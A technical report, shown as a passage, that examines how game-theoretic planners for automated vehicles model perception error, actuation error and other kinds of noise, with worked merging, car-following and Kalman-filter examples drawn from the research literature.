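# Perception and Actuation Noise in Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving

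## What does a game-theoretic driving planner assume about what drivers see and do?

A driving planner is the part of an automated vehicle's software that chooses acceleration and steering based on a picture of the surrounding traffic. A game-theoretic planner makes this choice while working out what other road users will choose, assuming that they too have goals and are watching everyone else. It uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. Researchers have applied game theory to lane changes, merges, roundabouts and junctions without signals.

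Many game-theoretic driving planners assume that every driver knows the exact position and speed of every vehicle, and that every vehicle does exactly what its driver decided. Neither assumption holds on real roads, where eyes and sensors measure distance imprecisely, brakes respond late, and gusts and potholes push cars off their intended paths.

### Two cars and a blocked lane

Suppose a barrier blocks one lane of a two-lane highway. Car B is in the blocked lane and has to merge into the open lane, where car A is close beside it. B prefers to merge ahead of A if A will slow down, and behind A if it won't. A prefers to keep its speed if B will wait. Each driver therefore needs to predict what the other will do before choosing an action.

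*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) describes the common alternative to a game as a pipeline. One module predicts where the human-driven cars will go, and another plans a path around those predictions as if the vehicle's actions could not change them. Car A would predict B's path without considering what B would do if A braked. The resulting driving can be far too timid, a problem roboticists call the "frozen robot", and is sometimes unsafe. Some planners make the opposite mistake of assuming that the human will accommodate whatever the automated car intends, which leads to aggressive driving.

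A small table with made-up scores shows how the two choices hang together.

| | B merges in front | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | A 1, B 3 | A 0, B 0 |
| A keeps its speed | A −10, B −10 | A 3, B 1 |

A does better to yield if B merges and to keep its speed if B waits. A driver's best response is the action that is best for that driver, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every driver's action is a best response to the others' actions, so nobody gains by changing alone. This game has two Nash equilibria, one in which A yields and B merges, and another in which A keeps its speed and B waits. The table doesn't determine which of the two will occur.

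Some payoff tables do not create this dependence. In *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, Lin and Tian (2025) illustrate merging with an example in which vehicle A scores 2 or 5 for yielding and 1 or 3 for accelerating, depending on what B does. Yielding scores higher whatever B does, so A could ignore B. Lin and Tian add that such dominant strategies are rare in realistic traffic.

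For planning on a real road, continuous quantities replace the table. The state $s$ holds the positions, speeds and headings of the road users at one moment. The action $a_i$ of driver $i$ is an acceleration and a steering angle. The utility $u_i$ is a number that scores how well things go for driver $i$, with credit for progress and deductions for danger and discomfort. A rule $f$, usually simple vehicle mechanics, carries the state forward by one time step:

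$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ collects the actions of all the drivers at time $t$. Driver $i$'s best response is

$$a_i^* = \arg\max_{a_i} u_i(a_i \mid s, a_{-i})$$

where "arg max" picks out the action with the highest utility and $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everybody except $i$. A set of actions that satisfies this equation for all drivers at once is a Nash equilibrium. When the plan covers many steps, $u_i$ becomes a sum over the steps and $a_i$ a whole sequence of actions.

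The state $s$ must include every quantity that $f$ needs to determine the next state. Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, gives the example of a vehicle described by its position, heading and steering angle. Without the heading, no equation can give the vehicle's next position, so the remaining quantities are not a state. When the state is sufficient, the next state depends only on the present one and the actions. A game that several players play repeatedly under this condition is a Markov game. Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, write its general form with a probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ for each possible next state. The equation with $f$ is the special case in which one next state has probability 1.

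*Towards a Systematic Computational Framework for Modeling Multi-Agent Decision-Making at Micro Level* (Dai, Xu and colleagues at Ford, 2020) simulates the blocked-lane case with both cars travelling at 31 metres per second (about 112 km/h) and the car in the blocked lane 80 metres short of the barrier. Each plan covers eight seconds in steps of 0.2 seconds, so each car must choose 40 accelerations and 40 steering angles. The utility rewards speeds near the limit and penalises rough control, straying from the lane and leaving the road. It also includes a risk premium, a penalty that starts before a car touches the barrier or the other car. The algorithm starts with both cars taking no action, then optimises each car's plan in turn while holding the other's fixed, until neither plan can be improved.

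The car in the blocked lane merged in front when it started 10 metres ahead, but slowed and fell in behind when the two cars started level. This order resulted from the utilities and starting positions, not from a programmed rule about who goes first. It must change at some lead between zero and 10 metres, though two runs are too few to show where. Near that point, a small misjudgement of the gap would be enough to make a driver plan for the wrong order.

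### Planning again at every step

A vehicle rarely carries out such a plan to the end. In receding-horizon planning, it executes only the first step, observes the new situation and plans again. Dai and colleagues propose a faster method of this kind for mixed traffic, in which each car looks one to three seconds ahead. Fisac and colleagues use a coarse game that looks five seconds ahead to guide a detailed plan, which covers half a second in steps of 0.1 seconds.

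Frequent replanning limits the damage from any single error because the planner soon replaces each plan with one based on a newer observation. But each new observation has its own error, and if successive errors are in the same direction, the planner will repeat its mistake many times a second.

### From the sensors to the wheels

In a physical car, the equations above are one stage of a loop. Sensors take readings, an estimator turns them into positions and speeds, the planner chooses an action, and software converts that choice into commands for the motor, brakes and steering. Those parts respond, the car moves, and the sensors take new readings. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026) built this loop on one-tenth-scale cars with a depth camera, a laser scanner, wheel encoders and a motion sensor. The loop ran 100 times a second,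 and the planner predicted 1.5 seconds ahead. Computing the game took at most 0.77 of the 10 milliseconds available in each cycle, so computing time did not limit the planner.

In this loop, the planner receives the perceived state $\hat{s}$, an estimate of the true state $s$, and outputs the intended action $a^*$, while the vehicle undergoes the executed action $\hat{a}$. The perception error $\varepsilon^s$ is the gap between $\hat{s}$ and $s$, and the execution error $\varepsilon^a$ is the gap between $\hat{a}$ and $a^*$. An idealised planner assumes both errors are zero, sometimes explicitly. Fisac and colleagues state that they assume the joint state is fully observable. Dai and colleagues assume that everyone has adequate sensing, allowing for some delay, and that agents "faithfully execute" the system's recommendations. Later in the same paper, they lift both assumptions in four equations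 that distinguish perceived states from true ones.

Kataria and colleagues tested a case in which two cars approach a crossing and each car's planner treats its own car as the leader, which moves first and expects the other to respond. In simulation with exact states, one car gave way. On hardware, the same game formulation ended in a collision, which they attributed to noisy estimates of position and speed. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the physical cars also had actuator delays and were not synchronised, and no hardware run gave the planners exact positions for comparison. The simulated run was also unsafe, since the reported distance between the cars' centres fell to 2.3 centimetres, at which cars of that scale would overlap. The case shows that an apparently safe result in simulation may not hold on hardware, but it leaves open how much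 $\varepsilon^s$ contributed to the failure.

### Describing an error

Most of the terms modellers use to describe errors in their equations come from statistics. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (Pei, Fussell and colleagues, 2017) begins by distinguishing random error from bias. A radar with random error reads sometimes too long and sometimes too short, so the average of many readings is close to the true distance. Averaging does not remove bias, so a radar with a bias of one metre still reads a metre too long on average.

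Variance measures the size of random error as the average squared distance of the readings from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, has the same unit as the readings. Covariance measures whether two errors vary together. For instance, an estimator that infers speed from successive positions tends to get speed wrong when it gets position wrong. Modellers often assume that errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which about 68 per cent of errors lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95 per cent within two.

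Noise also differs in how it enters. Additive noise has the same size whatever it disturbs: a range sensor with a standard deviation of half a metre at 10 metres has half a metre at 100 metres too. Multiplicative noise grows with the quantity. An error of 2 per cent comes to 20 centimetres at 10 metres and to 2 metres at 100. Process noise $w_t$ bypasses both the sensors and the controls and disturbs the motion directly:

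$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + w_t$$

A side wind that shifts a correctly steered car is process noise, and a brake that delivers less than commanded is execution error. The boundary between the two is partly a modelling choice. In Pei and colleagues' formulation, $w_t$ stands for all the uncertainty in the system's motion, so it would include the effect of a weak brake.

Li gives two reasons for estimating the state instead of reading it directly from the sensors: measurements contain errors, and they are often incomplete. For example, satellite positioning gives a car's position but not its heading. Estimation therefore combines the readings with a system model (how the state evolves) and a measurement model (what a sensor would measure in a given state). The result is a belief, which is a probability distribution over the true state given the observations so far.

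The standard tool for this is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. At every step it predicts the state from the previous estimate, takes a measurement, and averages the two with weights that depend on their variances. For a single quantity, with prediction $x_1$ of variance $\sigma_1^2$ and measurement $x_2$ of variance $\sigma_2^2$, Pei and colleagues give

$$K = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}, \qquad y = x_1 + K(x_2 - x_1), \qquad \sigma_y^2 = (1-K)\,\sigma_1^2$$

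where $K$ is the Kalman gain, $y$ the new estimate and $\sigma_y^2$ its variance.

Suppose car A's filter predicts a gap of 20 metres to car B, with a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 metres), and the radar then reads 23 metres with a variance of 1. The gain is 4/(4+1) = 0.8. The new estimate is 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 22.4 metres, much closer to the radar reading because the radar is more reliable. The new variance is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, lower than that of either the prediction or the reading. Over the next 0.2 seconds the gap closes at 5 metres per second, so the filter predicts 21.4 metres. If process noise adds a variance of 1.2 during that time, the variance rises to 2.0, and the next reading reduces it again.

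When the filter estimates several quantities, matrices of variances and covariances replace the single numbers, and the covariances let a position reading correct the speed as well. The formulas need only these variances and covariances, so the errors do not have to be normally distributed. Pei and colleagues call the belief that they do a common misconception. The sources must be unbiased, however. If a radar always overstates distance by a metre, its readings shift the estimate towards the wrong value while the filter's calculated uncertainty shrinks.

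Even when everything works, $\varepsilon^s$ shrinks but does not reach zero. In the example, car A's error still has a standard deviation of about 0.9 metres. Whether its planner may use the estimate of 22.4 and ignore the variance of 0.8 is a separate question. Another is what happens when car B runs its own filter on its own readings. *Multi-Robot Coordination via Stochastic Dynamic Games with Strategic Decentralized Sparse Estimation* (Qiu, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) studies that setting for groups of robots.

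### What the other driver wants

A planner can know every position to the centimetre and still not know whether B intends to merge. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an automated vehicle has no direct access to other people's intentions, goals or planned manoeuvres and must infer them from motion and context. This uncertainty concerns B's utility $u_B$ or plan, and is distinct from uncertainty about the physical state $s$. A better radar removes much of the uncertainty about $s$ but helps little in predicting a driver who has not yet decided what to do.

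*Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives each driver a type, such as "turning left" or "aggressive", and assumes that all drivers assign the same probabilities to the types. Each driver then picks the plan that does best on average over the types the others may have, which makes the interaction a Bayesian game. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) refines the types, so that a driver who intends to yield may either slow gently or brake suddenly. Huang and colleagues also list behavioural uncertainty, in which a driver with known goals does not reliably pick the best action. Fisac and colleagues model this by drawing the human's action at random, with better actions more probable, but they assume that the state is perfectly known.

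This report covers perception and execution noise, so intentions matter here mainly when noise affects a planner's estimate of them. It often does, because a planner infers intentions from observed motion. If B starts to yield by braking gently, at 1 metre per second squared, B's speed falls by only 0.2 metres per second in one planning step of 0.2 seconds. A sensor whose speed readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second cannot distinguish this from B holding a steady speed, and A has to decide before the difference is detectable.

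## How do the equations separate the perceived from the true state, and the intended from the executed action?

Dai and colleagues first solved their driving model without noise. They then put errors back in, in order to check whether the results survive small disturbances, to fit the model to recorded driving, and to design better traffic rules. The version with noise keeps two copies of the state and two copies of the action. For driver $i$ at time $t$, it starts with what the driver sees:

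$$\hat{s}_{i,t} = s_{i,t} + \varepsilon^s_{i,t}$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ includes the nearby vehicles as well as the driver's own. The error is indexed by $i$, so two drivers can misjudge the same gap by different amounts.

Engineers use the same split outside game theory. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) represents a vehicle's entire sensing and perception software as $\text{PEM}(W) = W + \varepsilon$, where PEM stands for "perception error model" and $W$ is the environment. An engineer then only has to describe how the software's list of vehicles differs from the vehicles that are there, not how a neural network produces that list from camera images.

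The driver then chooses an action:

$$a^*_{i,t}(\hat{s}_{i,t}) = \arg\max_{a}\ \tilde{u}_i(a, \hat{s}_{i,t}; h)$$

The function $\tilde{u}_i$ scores an action by its likely consequences over the next $h$ time steps. It depends on $\hat{s}$ because the driver has no other information. The maximisation has no error term of its own, so noise can affect the choice only through $\hat{s}$.

What the car does may differ from what the driver chose, because a foot presses the brake too lightly or the brakes respond weakly:

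$$\hat{a}_{i,t} = a^*_{i,t}(\hat{s}_{i,t}) + \varepsilon^a_{i,t}$$

Finally, the traffic moves on:

$$s_{i,t+1} = f(\hat{a}_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

This update starts from the true state, so a driver who believes the gap is 19 metres when it is 18 will hit the car ahead after closing 18 metres. The perceived state affects the next true state only by influencing the driver's action.

The last equation is printed with $\tilde{f}$ instead of $f$, although elsewhere in the paper $\tilde{f}$ is the driver's simplified forecast of the traffic. The tilde looks like a typo, since the surrounding text describes the actual motion and the accompanying algorithm uses $f$. Implementing the equation as printed would make the simulated traffic move as the driver expected it to.

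Putting the equations together shows that the executed action carries two errors:

$$\hat{a} - a^*(s) = \big[a^*(s+\varepsilon^s) - a^*(s)\big] + \varepsilon^a$$

The left side is the difference between what the car does and what the driver would have chosen with perfect perception. The execution error $\varepsilon^a$ appears as a separate term. The bracket contains the effect of misperception, which is implicit in $a^*(\hat{s})$ in the shorter notation. An observer who knows the true state and measures the car's acceleration sees only the sum of these two terms.

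Dai and colleagues attribute perception and actuation errors to instruments, to human misjudgement and clumsy execution, and to slopes, potholes, bad weather and poor light. They model both errors as additive for simplicity and note that multiplicative errors may sometimes fit better.

### A car-following example

Suppose a driver follows another car and aims for a gap of 20 metres, using the rule

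$$a^* = 0.2\,(g - 20) + 0.6\,r$$

where $g$ is the gap in metres and $r$ is the lead car's speed minus the driver's own, in metres per second. The rule and its numbers are invented, and it stands in for the maximisation above.

The true gap is 18 metres and the lead car is 1 metre per second slower, so a driver who perceived both correctly would choose 0.2 × (−2) + 0.6 × (−1) = −1.0 m/s². But this driver perceives a gap of 19 metres and a relative speed of −0.7 m/s, and therefore chooses 0.2 × (−1) + 0.6 × (−0.7) = −0.62 m/s². The brakes then deliver slightly less than the driver intended, an execution error of +0.1, so the car's actual acceleration is −0.52 m/s². It brakes about half as hard as it should. Perception accounts for 0.38 of the total deviation of 0.48, and execution for 0.10. Comparing the driver's command with the car's deceleration would reveal only the execution error.

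Over the next 0.2 seconds the true gap shrinks to 17.8 metres. If the lead car holds its speed, the relative speed goes from −1 to about −0.90, whereas error-free braking would have brought it to −0.80. The rule now gives −0.98 m/s² for the true state instead of −0.92, so the driver will tend to brake a little harder to make up for the earlier weak braking. This correction depends on the update starting from $s$. A simulation that started from $\hat{s}$ would put the next gap at 18.86 metres, more than a metre too long, because it would treat the driver's perception error as part of the true state.

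To find the typical size of the deviation, treat the errors as random draws that average zero. Let the standard deviations be 0.5 metres for the gap, 0.3 metres per second for the relative speed and 0.2 m/s² for execution, and let the three errors be independent. Since the rule is linear, the executed action is

$$\hat{a} = -1.0 + 0.2\,\varepsilon^g + 0.6\,\varepsilon^r + \varepsilon^a$$

where $\varepsilon^g$ and $\varepsilon^r$ are the errors in gap and relative speed. The variances of independent errors add up, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient:

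$$\text{Var}(\hat{a}) = 0.2^2 \times 0.5^2 + 0.6^2 \times 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.0100 + 0.0324 + 0.0400 = 0.0824$$

The standard deviation is about 0.29 m/s². If the errors follow a normal distribution, the executed acceleration lies between roughly −1.57 and −0.43 m/s² in 95 per cent of cases.

Perception accounts for slightly more than half of this variance, and most of that share comes from the speed error. A sensor that halved the speed error would reduce the spread from 0.29 to 0.24, while one that halved the gap error would reduce it only to 0.27. The importance of an error therefore depends on both its size and how strongly the decision rule reacts to the misjudged quantity. It also depends on whether errors occur together. If the driver tends to overestimate the gap and the relative speed at the same moments, with a correlation of 0.5, the spread rises to 0.32.

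For a rule that isn't linear, the same calculation works approximately, with the slopes of the rule at the true state in place of 0.2 and 0.6:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{a}) \approx \nabla a^*(s)^{\top}\, \Sigma_s\, \nabla a^*(s) + \sigma_a^2$$

Here $\nabla a^*$ is the vector of slopes, $\Sigma_s$ is the covariance matrix of the perception errors, and $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the execution error. The approximation fails where the best action jumps. In the blocked-lane case, this happens near the lead at which the best action switches from merging in front to merging behind.

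### How adaptiveSeek chooses an action

Dai and colleagues choose $a^*$ in the equations above with a decision rule they call adaptiveSeek. They modelled it on how people seem to drive, which is to look at the traffic, guess roughly what will happen over the next few seconds, act, and look again.

At each step, the algorithm forecasts a path for every nearby vehicle. It predicts that a vehicle showing no sign of a manoeuvre will keep its current speed and heading, and that one crossing the lane divider will complete its lane change. If a vehicle could plausibly take several paths, the algorithm plans for the most dangerous one.

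It then tries out candidate accelerations and steering angles for the driver's own car. Each candidate leads to a simulated future of $h$ steps, with the score

$$\tilde{u}_i(a, \hat{s}; h) = \sum_k w_k\, g_k\big(\phi^{(k)}; h\big)$$

where each $\phi^{(k)}$ is one component of the utility, such as progress or closeness to another car, $w_k$ is its weight, and $g_k$ condenses the $h$ values of that component into one. For progress and lane-keeping, $g_k$ takes the average over the look-ahead. For smoothness it uses only the first step. For collisions it takes the worst value.

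The barrier experiment shows why the worst value matters. The collision penalty had a weight of −14 and the look-ahead was 15 steps, so a predicted overlap lasting one step would subtract about 14 points. Averaging over the look-ahead would reduce that to less than 1 point.

The car executes the chosen action for only one step, then the algorithm runs again with a new perceived state. The algorithm chooses each action as if $\hat{s}$ were the true state. It does not account for the size of $\varepsilon^s$, so any extra caution has to come from the risk premium in the utility.

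The look-ahead of 1 to 3 seconds is a compromise. Dai and colleagues found that planning for the next step alone was not enough. With a very long look-ahead, the decision depends mostly on moments too far ahead for the forecast to be believable, because the forecast assumes that other drivers carry on as they are.

The forecast is also weak at short range, because the other cars in it don't respond to the candidate action. Fisac and colleagues criticised pipelines that predict first and then plan for the same reason. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their simplification turns the game into a control problem for each driver at each step. The drivers still influence one another, but one step late. For example, if A brakes, B sees a larger gap at the next step and moves into it.

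In practice, the maximisation is a search over a grid of possible actions. In *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers on a single-lane ring road with a grid of 41 accelerations, spaced 0.25 m/s² apart from −6 to 4 m/s². A small perception error therefore either leaves the chosen acceleration unchanged or shifts it by at least 0.25 m/s². Shen and colleagues smoothed out these steps by taking a weighted average of all 41 accelerations, with weights that rise steeply with utility.

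### Why noise forces betaNash to start again

The merging results in the previous section came from betaNash, which optimises each car's whole plan in turn. Unlike adaptiveSeek, betaNash requires all drivers to know one another's utilities. Dai and colleagues think this may be realistic only when all vehicles are automated and a central controller solves the game. Its computing time also grows with at least the square of the number of vehicles, while adaptiveSeek's grows roughly in proportion to that number.

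Without noise, solving the game once is enough. Each car follows its sequence of actions, the traffic reaches the calculated state, and the rest of each sequence is still a best response to the others. With noise, the traffic can reach a different state. If the merging car accelerates by 0.1 m/s² less than planned for two seconds, it is 20 centimetres behind its planned position and 0.2 metres per second too slow, and the remaining actions were calculated for a state that did not occur. Dai and colleagues therefore require betaNash to solve for the equilibrium again in every period, starting from the state that noise has produced. Solving again also lets vehicles enter or leave the game, which a single eight-second plan for a fixed set of cars doesn't allow.

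*Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) distinguishes open-loop from feedback equilibria. In an open-loop equilibrium, the players see only the initial state and commit to a sequence of actions. In a feedback equilibrium, they see the current state at each step and follow a strategy that depends on it. Dai and colleagues describe the betaNash solution as subgame perfect, which means that it would still be an equilibrium if play restarted from any state the game could reach. That description seems too strong, because their algorithm holds the other drivers' action sequences fixed whatever state arises, which makes the result an open-loop plan. After a disturbance, such a plan doesn't specify what to do in the state the cars are actually in.

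Solving the game again at every step makes the actions depend on the current state, but it doesn't produce a feedback equilibrium. Within each new solution, a driver still takes the others' action sequences as fixed and ignores how they would react if the driver's car slipped or swerved. *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control* (2026) also solves short open-loop games repeatedly, but sets their length and the penalty on the final state so that the resulting motion comes close to the feedback equilibrium. It bounds the remaining difference for games without constraints, so the bound doesn't carry over directly to driving, where road edges and braking limits are constraints.

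A feedback strategy can also be computed directly. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, give each vehicle a planned trajectory and a rule for correcting its steering and acceleration when the traffic departs from the plan:

$$\delta a_{i,t} = -P_{i,t}\,\delta s_t - \alpha_{i,t}$$

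Here $\delta s_t$ is the departure of the state from the plan, and $\delta a_{i,t}$ is the change in driver $i$'s action. The matrix $P_{i,t}$ sets how strongly the driver responds to each part of the departure, and $\alpha_{i,t}$ is an adjustment that applies even when the state matches the plan. The solver computes these rules for all the vehicles together, so each plan accounts for how the others respond. Because the solver approximates the game around one set of trajectories, the rules are reliable only for modest departures.

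Repeated solving also causes problems when the game has more than one equilibrium. When the car in the blocked lane had a 10-metre lead, betaNash usually produced a merge in front, but it occasionally produced a merge behind when Dai and colleagues started the search from random actions. A planner that searched from random starting points five times a second could switch from one merge to the other partway through the manoeuvre, even with perfect sensors. Starting each search from the previous solution would make this less likely.

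### The barrier experiment with both methods

Dai and colleagues ran adaptiveSeek on the same two blocked-lane cases, again for eight seconds in steps of 0.2 seconds. They kept the utility weights. They set the look-ahead to 3 seconds and started the penalty for hitting the barrier around 10 metres before it instead of 5, so that both drivers would react to the barrier from the start. At 31 metres per second, a car covers 93 metres in 3 seconds, so the forecast reaches a barrier 80 or 90 metres away. With a look-ahead of 2 seconds, the forecast would cover only 62 metres and would not yet include the barrier.

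Under adaptiveSeek, the cars merged in the same order as under betaNash in both cases. In the front merge, the car in the open lane slowed down and then caught up. In the rear merge, it accelerated and shifted slightly to the left. The paths were nearly identical to the equilibrium ones, but the cars needed at least 2 seconds more than the 5 or 6 seconds they took under betaNash. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to coordination, since betaNash determines both plans together, while each adaptiveSeek driver has to wait and see what the other does.

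This is reasonable evidence that adaptiveSeek can substitute for the equilibrium in a simple merge, but weak evidence for broader claims. The experiment used only two starting positions and gave both cars the same utility, with weights that the researchers chose by intuition. The reported runs are free of noise, so $\hat{s}$ equals $s$ and $\hat{a}$ equals $a^*$. The experiment therefore compares two ways of choosing an action but does not test the equations for perception and actuation error.

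Dai and colleagues write in their conclusion that their solutions appear reasonably robust to small random noise. They do not report the size of the noise, the number of runs or the change in the outcome, so the statement is hard to use. How much noise a planner can tolerate will also depend on how clear a lead one car has.

Later work with adaptiveSeek supports the claim in a different setting. Shen and colleagues simulated 10 to 40 cars on a 314-metre ring road to find the cruising speed at which automated cars best smooth out stop-and-go waves. They added noise at every time step (a third of a second), with standard deviations of 0.05 m in position, 0.1 m/s in speed and 0.1 m/s² in acceleration. Huang and Hu (2025), in a companion paper with the same main title, *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, analysed the model without noise or differences between drivers. The two studies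 produced similar curves, and Huang and Hu conclude that noise and driver differences leave the qualitative results unchanged as long as they are not too large.

That finding concerns traffic waves, and an average over dozens of cars can look right while individual cars come too close. Shen and colleagues had slightly raised the risk premium and reduced the acceleration noise from the values they took from real drivers, to avoid occasional collisions in very long simulations. Their simulated drivers also saw the exact state, so the study does not show how well adaptiveSeek handles perception error.

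### What the equations leave out

The equations treat each perceived state $\hat{s}_t$ as a raw reading, the current true state plus an error, and do not combine it with earlier readings. A real vehicle would pass its readings through a Kalman filter or something similar. If a filter halved the variance of both perception errors in the car-following example, the spread of the executed action would fall from 0.29 to 0.25 m/s². If $\varepsilon^s$ is instead read as the error that remains after filtering, independent draws would misrepresent how long a mistake lasts, because a filter carries part of each error over to the next estimate.

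The published algorithm for adaptiveSeek leaves out more than the equations do, because it gives each driver the true state and adds noise only to the best action it finds. In the example, this would produce a spread of 0.20 m/s² instead of 0.29. A modeller could compensate by enlarging the action noise to 0.29, but the result would be correct only near one traffic situation, because perception error has a larger effect where the decision rule is steeper, while added action noise is the same everywhere.

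When researchers fit the model to recorded traffic, any misperception they don't account for looks like noise in the executed actions. This is one reason *Calibration of Human Driving Behavior and Preference Using Naturalistic Traffic Data* (2021) warns that its estimates of action noise are probably much too high.

Dai and colleagues list slopes, bumps and potholes among the sources of noise, but the state update has no term for them, so they have to enter through $\varepsilon^a$. This works well for some disturbances. A 2 per cent uphill slope, for example, reduces a car's acceleration by about 0.2 m/s², the same as an acceleration error of that size. It works less well for a gust from the side, which can push a car sideways without turning it, because a steering error that moved the car equally far would also change its heading.

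Shen and colleagues add noise directly to the updates of position, speed and acceleration, and for simplicity ignore the difference between perceived and true state. Their model also lets the acceleration lag behind the driver's command, with 70 per cent of any discrepancy carrying over to the next step. Dai and colleagues' equations, by contrast, can represent a misjudged gap but not a sideways push.

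Delay is a further source of difference between $\hat{s}$ and $s$. In the model of Khakpour and colleagues, drivers respond to where other vehicles were a moment ago, while the true positions move on. In the notation used here, a delay of $D$ steps gives

$$\varepsilon^s_t = s_{t-D} - s_t$$

for the states of the other vehicles. A car crossing at 10 metres per second appears 5 metres behind its true position to a driver with a delay of half a second. This error isn't random, it grows with the other car's speed, and averaging many looks doesn't remove it. The model makes an exception for imminent contact. The term that stops vehicles from passing through each other uses the true positions, so the simulated drivers perceive the last moments before a collision perfectly.

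Khakpour and colleagues estimated a delay for individual drivers, along with nine other parameters, using recordings of 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. Including the delay significantly improved the fit but did not help predict drivers outside the data used to fit the model. When they gave each of 96 new vehicles the average delay of its group, the mean position error rose from 7.42 to 7.66 metres, and they set the delay to zero for those predictions.

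## When is the noise additive, and when does it scale, persist or saturate?

Dai and colleagues do not specify the distribution of their two error terms, which may be independent from one moment to the next or may each carry over part of their previous value. The choice of distribution affects how a car should drive. For example, braking more gently reduces the error if the brakes are off by 10 per cent of the command, but not if they are off by 0.5 m/s² whatever the command.

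### Errors that grow with distance or with the command

On an open road, the jitter in a satellite position fix is about the same size wherever the car is in its lane, so the additive form $\hat{s} = s + \varepsilon^s$ with a fixed standard deviation describes it well.

Distances estimated from a camera image behave differently. Software can work out how far away a car is from how large it looks, but only by assuming how large it really is. If the assumed size is 5 per cent too large, the estimated distance is 5 per cent too long at any range. This error is multiplicative in the state:

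$$\hat{d} = (1+\eta)\,d$$

Here $d$ is the distance and $\eta$ is a random fraction that averages zero over many vehicles.

Some errors grow even faster with distance. Suppose the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels and the car ahead is 1.5 metres tall. At 30 metres the car's image is 50 pixels high, so a one-pixel mistake shifts the distance estimate by about 2 per cent, or 0.6 metres. At 60 metres the image is 25 pixels high, so the same mistake shifts the estimate by about 4 per cent, or 2.4 metres.

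Execution errors can also be proportional. If the software calculates brake force for a car of 1,500 kilograms and the loaded car weighs 1,800, the car decelerates at only 83 per cent of the intended rate. It falls short by 0.17 m/s² when the command is 1 m/s², and by 1 m/s² when the command is 6. This error is multiplicative in the action:

$$\hat{a} = (1+\eta)\,a^*$$

A single system can have both forms of noise. *Optimal Covariance Steering for Continuous-Time Linear Stochastic Systems With Multiplicative Noise* (Liu and Tsiotras, 2022) includes both in one model.

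### Errors that last

A gust or a gentle hill disturbs a car for longer than one planning step. The simplest model of such an error is a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1):

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \rho\,\varepsilon_t + \xi_t$$

The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the error that carries over, and $\xi_t$ is a new independent draw. Errors $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $\rho^k$.

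Acceleration errors of the same size cause larger speed errors when they persist, because they add up over time. Suppose a car drives for ten steps of 0.2 seconds, and its acceleration error at each step has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the final speed error has a standard deviation of 0.13 m/s. This rises to 0.34 m/s if successive errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$, and to 0.40 m/s if the error never changes.

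*Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors* models steering with lasting disturbances to the car's yaw rate, filtered to remove most fluctuations faster than 0.5 Hz. Drivers' own errors can also last. In the paper's simulator data, 15 drivers on a straight road kept the wheel still in 91 per cent of the recorded time steps and adjusted it about once a second, so a slightly wrong adjustment would often remain until the next one.

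A constant bias, $\varepsilon_t = b$, persists over time. One cause is a steering sensor with a misplaced zero point. If the sensor reads straight ahead when the front wheels point 0.1 degrees to the left, a car with a 2.88-metre wheelbase travelling at 30 metres per second drifts about 1.1 metres sideways in two seconds. The planner can detect the drift from lane-position readings and correct it.

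Delay in execution means that the car carries out an old command:

$$\hat{a}_t = a^*_{t-D}$$

The resulting error is zero while the command is steady and largest when it changes abruptly, as in an emergency stop, where brake pressure takes time to build. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 3 metres during every tenth of a second of delay.

Many actuators respond gradually instead of pausing and then obeying. Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2025), in *Optimal Modified Feedback Strategies in LQ Games under Control Imperfections*, model this lag as

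$$\hat{a}_{t+1} = \alpha\,\hat{a}_t + (1-\alpha)\,a^*_t$$

Under a steady command, the error shrinks by the factor $\alpha$ at each step. If $\alpha$ is close to 1, the error behaves almost like a constant bias.

Rabbani and colleagues simulated two carts connected by a spring and a damper, with a player controlling each cart. Both players followed their Nash equilibrium strategies. When the second player's force lagged with a time constant of 0.8 seconds, the first player's cost rose by 51 per cent, from 325 to 492. A rule that also responded to the measured execution error cut that cost to 440, recovering about a third of the loss. The lag had also raised the second player's cost from 330 to 492, and the rule raised it further to 556. The test was severe because the run lasted only 0.6 seconds, in which time an actuator with this lag reaches only about half of a steady command.

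### Missing vehicles and brakes at their limit

Perception software can also miss a vehicle completely, for instance when a lorry hides a motorcycle. For vehicle $j$,

$$\hat{s}^{\,j}_t = \begin{cases} s^j_t + \varepsilon^s_t & \text{with probability } p \\ \text{absent} & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

A larger variance doesn't represent a missed detection, because a planner that allows for an uncertain gap still includes the vehicle in its plan. A false detection is the opposite error, and it may make the car brake unnecessarily, for example when a radar classifies an echo from a metal sign as a vehicle.

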